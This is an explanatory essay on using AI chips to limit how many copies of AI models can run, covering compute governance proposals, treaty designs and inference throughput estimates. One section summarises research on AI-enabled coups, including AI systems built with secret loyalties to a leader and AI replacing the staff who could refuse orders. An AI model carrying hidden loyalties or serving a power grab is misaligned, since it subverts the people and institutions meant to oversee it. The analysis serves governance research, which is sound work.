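# Computing Power as a Brake on AI That Can Be Copied and Sped Up

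## Why skilled people limited what could be done, and what copying changes

Compute, short for computing power, means the chips that AI models run on and the calculations those chips perform. Compute governance is the use of those chips to govern AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways a government can do this: monitor who has large amounts of compute, steer it toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off access or building limits into the hardware. The United States, for example, already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

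Heim and colleagues focused mostly on making new models, which takes tens of thousands of chips. But chips also limit how many models can run at once, and that limit matters more as models take over work that used to require trained people. When only people could do such work, a company, state or criminal group could do only as much of it as its skilled members had time for. Anyone who has a model can copy it, but each copy needs chips to run, so chips might come to limit large or dangerous projects roughly as the supply of experts has.

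### Scarce experts

An expert takes years to train, is expensive, works at human speed and can do only one job at a time. Nuclear weapons design shows how tight a limit this can be. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. On those figures, a government that decided in 1960 to train 50 more would have waited until about 1970, however much it spent.

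It takes so long because much of what a designer knows is not written down. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and people gain it through practice or by working beside somebody who has it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, contrasts it with explicit knowledge, the kind that fits in a document or a computer file. Carrigan's example is Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their centrifuges broke apart, and for some time nobody knew why. The technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and a drop of sweat is more than enough to unbalance a centrifuge turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute.

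Full access to the files did not save Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, from the same sort of trouble. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had put on paper. Their first two tests fizzled, and one failed even to bring down the tower that held the device. (They were also trying out novel designs, as Dennis points out, so inexperience was not the whole problem.)

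Libya is the extreme case. Its government pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, and spent enormous sums. Near the end, according to *Libya Nuclear Overview* from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from Pakistan but had finished assembling only one group of nine. It had also obtained a blueprint for a fission weapon, but later told international inspectors that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate it. The main nuclear research center had employed 750 Libyan scientists and technicians in 1979, by NTI's count. But *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reports that Libyan scientists often did not show up for work, and that the government could not simply fire them, partly because the country had so few. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike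 in 1977. When equipment broke, no one knew how to fix it.

Braut-Hegghammer mostly blames the weakness of the Libyan state, whose institutions Gaddafi had largely dismantled in the 1970s. That seems right, and it makes Libya weaker evidence for the importance of experts than it might appear. Plans and machines were useless to Libya without experts, but a few hundred more experts might have achieved little under that government.

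A shortage of skilled people did not usually stop a determined state for good. North Korea, for example, eventually built a nuclear bomb. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", and the delay was useful because it gave other governments time to notice and respond.

Cyber operations face the same limit. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined the training of operators who work inside foreign networks for US Cyber Command. Training and certifying one operator takes between one and nearly three years, and the military services put the cost at $220,000 to $500,000. Adding a hundred operators would therefore cost $22 million to $50 million and might take nearly three years. Army officials also told GAO that some officers left the military soon after finishing the course.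 Even a large workforce can have shortages. US military cyberspace operations employ about 61,000 military and civilian personnel, by a later GAO count, yet in 2021 four of the six Marine Corps cyber career fields were below 80 percent of their authorized strength.

### What a copy costs

A trained AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. On July 27, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and scored close to the leading American models of that summer on many tests of programming and office work. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It takes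 about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, and about three and a half hours over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second.

The copy needs no schooling of its own. All the learning happens during training, the computation that produces the weights, and the developer pays for that once. Training is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The figure 10²⁶ FLOP recurs in regulation, and Heim and colleagues mention it as an example of a threshold for rules on training. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is a widely used AI chip (a processor built for AI calculations). Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to do that much computation. Twenty thousand of them, running at 40 percent of peak, would need about five months.

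Skill has moved from people into machines before. Dennis describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories could buy. A model's weights hold a much wider range of skills, including some that nobody has managed to write down, and are as easy to send as a blueprint. A copy of a model has everything the original learned in training, whereas Livermore's designers had the documents from Los Alamos but lacked the experience.

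Copying a model also copies the gaps in its abilities. If a model cannot work out why centrifuges are failing, a thousand copies of it will probably fail in much the same way, and none of them has hands to do the physical work.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, has tried to put the advantage of copying into a formula. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips and can then run each instance of it on a few dozen. Running a finished model is called inference. Write T for the compute that goes into training and I for the compute that goes into inference. Output is then

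f(T, I) = g(T) × I

where g(T) stands for how good the model is. With the model fixed, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and yields twice the output. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other: for many tasks, a model with ten times the training needs roughly a tenth of the inference compute to do equally well. That makes output proportional to I × Tᶜ, with c somewhere around 1, so doubling both kinds of compute roughly quadruples the output. Human organizations have no equivalent, since they cannot duplicate a worker.

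The formula is an idealization. Epoch AI notes that the trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude and that the value of c is quite uncertain. Doubling the copies also doubles the output only when the work divides into separate jobs, as it does in probing a thousand company networks for weaknesses but not in designing a single warhead.

Copies are also quick. Models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. That is about 1,500 words a minute, at any hour of the day. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pictures millions of such systems working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but how many can run at once depends on the data center's computing power.

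### What a running copy uses

A copy of Kimi K3's weights on a disk does nothing until somebody loads it into the fast memory attached to AI chips, where it has to stay for as long as the model runs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone fill 20 of them. Nvidia's newer B300 chips hold about 288 gigabytes each, so six would be enough. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Copying the file takes 21 minutes, but the chips to run a second copy cost a few hundred thousand dollars, or the equivalent in rent. Smaller models need far less hardware.

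Producing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight used. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any given token, so each token takes about 208 billion FLOP, plus some extra to process the earlier text. A person doing one sum per second would need 6,600 years for that. An H100 at peak speed would need a fifth of a millisecond, though in practice chips are idle much of the time while weights load from memory.

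Operators reduce the waiting by running many copies of the model at once from one loaded set of weights. Each copy is one instance of the model working on one task. The copies share the weights, but each has its own working memory, which grows with the length of the task. Epoch AI calculated that an earlier Kimi model needed about 280 megabytes of working memory per copy for a task of 8,000 tokens.

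An H100 uses up to 700 watts of power, so 20 of them use up to 14 kilowatts, not counting cooling. That is about as much as a dozen American homes use on average.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI estimates their combined performance at 2 million H100-equivalents. At peak speed, the chips together would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 hours.

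### Too few chips, or chips under control

A group may be unable to run as many copies as it would like because of natural scarcity, when the world does not have enough chips. It may also be limited by deliberate control, when there are chips to spare but someone with authority over them decides that the group will not get any.

Computing power is naturally scarce in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The estimates are rough (the one for demand runs from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second), but they are consistent with the tighter usage limits software developers have run into, which Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* treats as a possible symptom of the shortage. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimated that the Nvidia chips in place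 at the end of 2024 could do the work of about 8 million people, compared with a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Both the stock of chips and the efficiency of models have grown a great deal since.

A shortage of chips raises their price, so the chips go to whoever pays, whatever they plan to use them for. A well-funded criminal group can therefore get copies of an AI that a hospital can't afford.

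People who deliberately control a resource can tell the two apart, at least in principle, and chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. Heim and colleagues give four reasons: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold physical objects, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. Data, algorithms and models are much harder to restrict. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, but suppliers can still refuse to sell or rent the 20 chips. Unlike natural scarcity, that refusal has to be enforced against buyers who smuggle, hide or steal chips.

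Access to experts was also limited by both scarcity and government control. Weapons designers were rare because they took ten years to train, though nobody had planned this as a safeguard. Governments then added controls. After 1991, the United States paid for peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not be tempted to sell their skills to other states. The mass exodus that the US government feared never happened. Meanwhile, as Carrigan observes, hardly anyone was monitoring who came into Russia to learn, and by 2003 the Russians had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at their reactor sites.

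For chips, scarcity and control depend on each other. While chips are scarce, a smuggler has to outbid legitimate buyers for every one. If they became plentiful, control would be the only limit left, and it would have to cover a far larger stock. That stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. The United States, by contrast, needed ten years to produce one more weapons designer. Experts could also refuse a job, whereas chips run whatever they are given unless somebody builds in a restriction. It is an open question whether limiting chips can restrict what gets done, as the limit on skilled people did.

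## Three views of computing power as a brake

People who have worked on this question give roughly three answers. Some think governments can hold back dangerous AI for as long as they need to by controlling chips, if the controls start soon and are strict. Others agree that this would work now but expect it to work less well each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Still others point out that limiting chips only restricts how much work AI can do, and that people who have chips can use them for whatever they like.

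### Chips can carry the load

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its chips. Nineteen people signed the paper, though they do not all agree with every claim in it. It bases its case on the same four properties of compute as the short version by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, but goes into more detail.

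Large clusters of chips are detectable. Amazon's cloud business, for example, announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings for such clusters can be as big as several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need permits and a lot of electricity. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts. A government might still hide one underground or inside a factory, and an inspector who finds a data center still would not know what is running in it.

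Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has them can keep other people from using them, for example by unplugging the network cable. Attempts to restrict access to information often fail. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is also measurable, down to each chip's memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can measure a team of scientists that way. Citation counts, for example, favor older researchers and vary from field to field.

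Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that cannot buy them will not catch up quickly.

Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on each property:

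| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgments rather than measurements, but compute rates better than skilled people on every row. That is encouraging for anyone who wants chips to replace experts as the limit.

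The last column is less encouraging because one copy of a finished model needs so few chips that Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to detect which computers were running it. That is one reason they want governments to step in earlier, while a developer is training the model on thousands of chips. They also advise governments to leave small amounts of compute alone, so their case is about big clusters, which a group would need to run a million copies but not to run ten.

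### A treaty built on chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most demanding program that relies on these properties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their agreement would delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which these researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and both countries would have a veto.

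The rules on training depend on how much computation a developer uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

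The ban starts at less computing power than developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that summer, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to the data center, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

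Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The number also fits the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision format would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models easily, but training an illegal model would take impractically long.

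Inspectors would monitor how the chips inside the declared facilities were used, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators reported. One of the simpler methods is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so chips connected this way can run a model but cannot train one. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

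The agreement has a large gap as a brake on copies, though, because it lets people keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They say that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well. That would be more invasive, and they are unsure how difficult it would be.

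The rule on clusters would still restrict running some models, because it limits memory as well as speed. An undeclared cluster may have no more than 1.28 terabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, so a group that loaded them onto undeclared AI chips would break the agreement even if it trained nothing. Plenty of smaller models would fit within the limit.

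Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips. They accept that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so any fixed cap would gradually stop working, and home computers might eventually be dangerous. They think the ban is practical partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and officials could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

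So the strictest plan for controlling chips still relies on a shortage of experts. If copies of a model can do the research, interviewing human researchers will not be enough, and inspectors will also have to find out what the running models are working on.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called a Compute Pause Button. It would build more of the enforcement into the chips, with tamper-proof caps on how much computation a chip may do and licenses that it needs to run. It would also add a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits on production. A panel of experts would lower the cap on training as methods improved, using tests of how well models perform for the compute used on them.

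Much of this hardware does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters, are the least developed. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors at first for much the same reason.

### The brake works now but wears out

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why control over chips might weaken. They write the performance of a model as

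p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on compute for training, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper for what they do, which raises f_h, and algorithms improve, which raises f_a.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less every year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance every year.

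Suppose that models above a certain performance can find serious weaknesses in software. At first nobody can train one. Then, for a while, only the biggest spender can. Later a medium-sized company can, and eventually so can an individual. By then the biggest spender has a better model.

Dangerous abilities will therefore usually appear first at a few large developers, whom governments can watch. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The delay is useful if people use it to prepare. For example, governments could tighten controls on laboratory equipment before many people can train a model that helps to design pathogens. The large developers could also use their better models for defense, and they could run more copies because they have more chips.

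A delay helps little if an ability favors attackers so heavily that no defense works. Pilz and colleagues think governments might then have to stop people from developing it, perhaps with a moratorium on some areas of research. But they expect a long pause to get harder to maintain as more people become able to break it, and they doubt that even strict oversight of compute would give governments full control.

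In their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people have to train an AI system before they can use it. They acknowledge that this step disappears when a developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

Hooker (2024) is more critical, arguing in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Hooker objects that nobody has justified that number or any other, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and methods also let small models overtake large ones. Aya 23 8B has only 4.5 percent as many weights as BLOOM 176B, an older model, but easily outperforms it. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models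 rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, but weaker evidence that anybody could build a leading model with few chips, since the large models in these comparisons were mostly old or mediocre. Hooker also compares models largely by their number of weights rather than by the compute spent on training, and a small model can take a lot of compute if the developer trains it on enough text. But the number of weights matters a great deal for running copies. A model with a twentieth of the weights needs roughly a twentieth of the memory to load, so the same chips can run many more copies of a smaller model that works just as well.

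Developers can also improve a model after training by using more compute each time it runs, for example by having it write out its reasoning or try a problem many times. This extra compute does not count toward a limit on training. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), it might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, though the gains level off. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it. Improving models this way is a serious problem for rules about training, but less so for control over chips in general, because running a model for longer takes more chip time.

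A fixed threshold may also catch too many models. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028, which could be more than regulators can examine properly. Hooker would instead adjust the threshold each year according to the models released, and combine it with other measures of risk.

Several researchers have argued both that control over chips works and that it becomes less effective over time. Heim and Pilz co-wrote the papers on the four properties and on compute efficiency. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but call them "one tool among many". Koopmanschap helped design the Compute Pause Button and then compared eight proposed agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), *How to Catch a GPU*, which concludes that finding hidden chips is the first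 task to become unworkable as the amount needed for a violation shrinks.

The disagreement is mostly about how long the brake will last and what people would accept to make it last longer. Scher and colleagues want it to last for decades if necessary, and would restrict a whole field of research to achieve that. Pilz and colleagues see it mainly as a way to gain time.

### Chips limit how much gets done, and not for whom

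Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that the people in charge of AI could use it to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. AI systems that do those jobs might make their help unnecessary. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

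No one has staged a coup like this, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on what future AI might be able to do. If the argument is right, a limit on chips leaves much of the danger in place, because it does little to stop a president or a company director who already has a large data center legally and with the inspectors' knowledge.

Excludability may even make things worse, since whoever can cut off everyone else's computing power can keep their own. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. They also note that employees can limit what their employer does, citing the protests at Google that led it to pull out of Project Maven, a military contract.

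Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places and keeps track of researchers. Under their agreement, the American and Chinese governments might also be able to switch chips off remotely. They argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a fair reply if superintelligence is close and the agreement prevents it. It is less convincing for existing models, since the agreement would leave them running in data centers that governments and large companies control.

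Limits on chips still help somewhat here, because a plotter with enough chips for a thousand copies cannot replace an army. Much depends on how many people share control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several parties access to the most advanced systems and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Sastry and colleagues discuss a mechanism that would require several parties to agree before anyone could start a risky training run.

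### Where the views part

The three views differ on six points:

- How many copies a given stock of chips can run. If a large data center can do the work of a few thousand people, chips limit a project about as tightly as experts did. If it can do the work of millions, even a small share of the world's chips is a great deal of labor.
- Whether AI research has to wait for chips. If researchers need large experiments to make progress, control over chips also slows the improvements that weaken it. If copies of a model can make progress mostly by thinking, the brake could wear out quickly.
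- How fast scarcity fades. Scher and colleagues hope to slow this by restricting research, while Pilz and colleagues mostly plan for it.
- What cloud providers and chips can enforce. Rules about running copies are only useful if somebody can tell what a customer's chips are doing, or if the chips can refuse.
- How much hardware escapes. A few thousand smuggled or stolen chips may be too few to train a leading model and still enough to run many copies of one.
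- Who holds the brake. People who mainly fear a rogue developer or a criminal group are more willing to put governments in charge of the chips than people who fear a coup.

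## How many copies a stock of chips can run, and how fast

The number of copies of a model that a set of chips can run depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast they fetch data from their memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works out how these two speeds combine for one model on one kind of machine.

The model is Kimi K2.6, an older and smaller relative of Kimi K3. It has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes. The machine is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, connected by links fast enough for them to work as a single computer. Together the chips have 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can read 576 terabytes a second from it. Their combined peak speed is 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in the four-bit format. Each user has one running copy of the model, sends it 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back.

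### Reading and writing

When a request comes in, the chips first process the whole input at once, in a stage called prefill. They store the results in the copy's working memory, the KV cache, so they do not have to process the same text again for every new word.

With 32 billion weights in use, each token takes 64 billion FLOP. For 8,000 tokens that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which takes the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Fetching the weights from memory takes another 0.9 milliseconds, but the chips do that only once for a whole group of users. For 100 users, the rack spends about 100 milliseconds calculating and 1 millisecond fetching data, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can calculate.

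The model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call this decoding. The chips have to fetch all the weights again for each token, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 868 milliseconds for a thousand tokens. The calculations for one user's thousand tokens take about half a millisecond, so if the rack served a single user, its calculating units would be idle more than 99.9 percent of the time while it wrote.

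Running many copies from one loaded set of weights avoids this waste, because each fetch of the weights serves every copy. Over the thousand tokens, each extra copy adds about half a millisecond for fetching its own KV cache and about half a millisecond of calculation. A rack can therefore run a hundred copies in barely more time than it needs for one.

There is one more trick. While the memory is busy with one group's output, the idle calculating units can start reading the next group's input. The time to serve a group of B users is then whichever is longer, all the fetching or all the calculating:

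cycle time = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds

The term 869 + 0.5B is the time in milliseconds spent fetching for B users. Most of it goes to fetching the weights and does not depend on the number of users. The term 1.5B is the time spent calculating, which is 1 millisecond per user for reading and half a millisecond per user for writing. The two times are equal at 869 users.

| Users at once (B) | Cycle time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
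|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | about 1,090 | about 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | about 770 | about 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.50 seconds | about 133 | about 667,000 |

### Fast copies or many copies

An operator can cut the number of users from 5,000 to 869 without losing output. The calculating units stay fully busy, so each remaining copy runs nearly six times as fast. Below 869 users, further cuts reduce output. Going from 869 to 100 makes each copy about 40 percent faster but lowers the rack's output by more than 80 percent. Even a single user would get only about 1,150 tokens per second, because of the limit on how fast the chips can fetch the weights.

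Real racks produce fewer tokens than their chips' rated speeds imply. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public collection of measurements by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The model fit the runs best with chips reaching 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, and losing 5 milliseconds on every step to communication and other overhead. These corrections lower a rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

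The overhead also makes speed more costly. Putting the three corrections into the formula above, as a rough calculation, gives an operator choices like these:

- 10,000 copies at about 35 tokens per second each, or 356,000 in total
- 1,000 copies at about 105 each, or 105,000 in total
- 100 copies at about 124 each, or 12,400 in total

So tripling the speed of each copy cuts the number of copies by 90 percent and total output by about 70 percent. Operators can reduce this loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. When memory is the limit, this can roughly triple generation speed.

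*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, projects an even steeper trade-off between speed and number of copies on future hardware. It considers a thousand specialized chips, each with more memory than a whole GB200 rack, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If the operator fits as many copies as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the operator instead spreads each loaded model over ten chips and serves ten users from it, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is thirty times as fast, but total output falls by 93 percent.

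Even at the slow setting of 35 tokens per second, a copy writes about four times as fast as a person thinks, if people think at around 380 words a minute. Running more slowly than that saves little, so a group with few chips will usually run many copies at a modest speed, and switch to fewer, faster copies only when each step has to wait for the one before.

The figure of 400,000 tokens per second is probably on the high side. Even the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives measurements from the summer of 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights. On Nvidia's B200 chips, the model generated 255 tokens per second per chip when each user received 75 tokens per second. At that rate, 72 chips would generate about 18,000 tokens per second, less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's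 figure. Output is lower partly because the model is larger, each user gets faster service and the chips are not joined in a rack. But an operator who wants fast copies of a large model should expect a rate closer to the lower figure.

### Longer inputs

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, often have to keep track of far more than 8,000 tokens. A programming agent has to read the code it is changing, the error messages and the record of what it has already tried. Epoch AI estimated how much output all the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips could produce at three input lengths. At the end of 2025, these chips filled about 48,000 racks and provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

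| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Worldwide output per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens |

The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest, but output falls by a factor of 40 because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which makes the work grow with the square of the length. The KV cache also grows, so a rack has room for fewer copies. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, it can hold the caches of about 46,000 copies. At 128,000 tokens, each copy would need about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack would have room for fewer than 3,000.

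The drop is probably smaller in practice. Epoch AI assumed that the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every thousand they write, whereas a real agent adds a little to the same conversation at each step. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, which replays real programming sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. This saves computation, but the cache takes up memory. SemiAnalysis also found that long conversations fill up the fast memory. Operators then have to move caches to slower memory and back.

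Because memory matters this much, counting chips by how fast they calculate can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its calculating capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure uses a new index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. H100-equivalents measure only calculation, so a government that set its limits in them would allow more running copies each year, even if it never raised the limit.

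### From tokens to workers

Using computing power as a brake on AI labor requires counting workers rather than tokens. Epoch AI attempted such a count in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It started by estimating, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day.

One way to estimate OpenAI's daily token capacity is to start from its hardware. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, about 44 percent of its total. Chips running a model usually reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, which leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but each token probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That works out to roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

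The other method estimates the total from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, including text the user never sees, and usage by outside developers adds another quarter, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a middle estimate of 19 trillion.

At 380 words a minute, a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens equals a day's thought from about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may greatly overstate its value.

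Epoch AI also looked at tests by METR, which measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

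That range is so wide that the median is not very informative. The count also covers only tasks that AI can already do. GPT-5 was cheap on those tasks. Epoch AI estimated that it could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

An older method gives a much lower number because it assumes that a digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which one common estimate puts at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. By that method, OpenAI's chips would support only about 100,000 workers. But a copy of GPT-5 writing 35 tokens per second uses roughly 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth as much. GPT-5 evidently does not have to imitate the brain to do the tasks it can do, so the brain-based count does not make sense for those tasks.

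Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. (A more detailed table in the same forecast lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second.) The forecast assumes chips that did not exist when Dean wrote it, and that developers will fit much greater ability into a model a fifth of the size. If they do not, the same chips will run far fewer copies.

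Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 1.1 million in the earlier October estimate. With everything else unchanged, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 11 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the entire world's computing power could support only 6.8 million.

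The gap comes mostly from the assumptions. 01.me, a personal blog, assumes that each copy writes 100 tokens per second without a break, and that a server with eight chips produces at most 3,000 tokens per second and averages half that. A server can therefore run 15 copies at once, each working the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day. The blog also expects a copy to produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person when writing code or documents, but no more than a person when clicking through ordinary office software. Depending on the task, 6.8 million copies could therefore add a negligible amount to the world's workforce or a large one.

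### How many tokens a day's work takes

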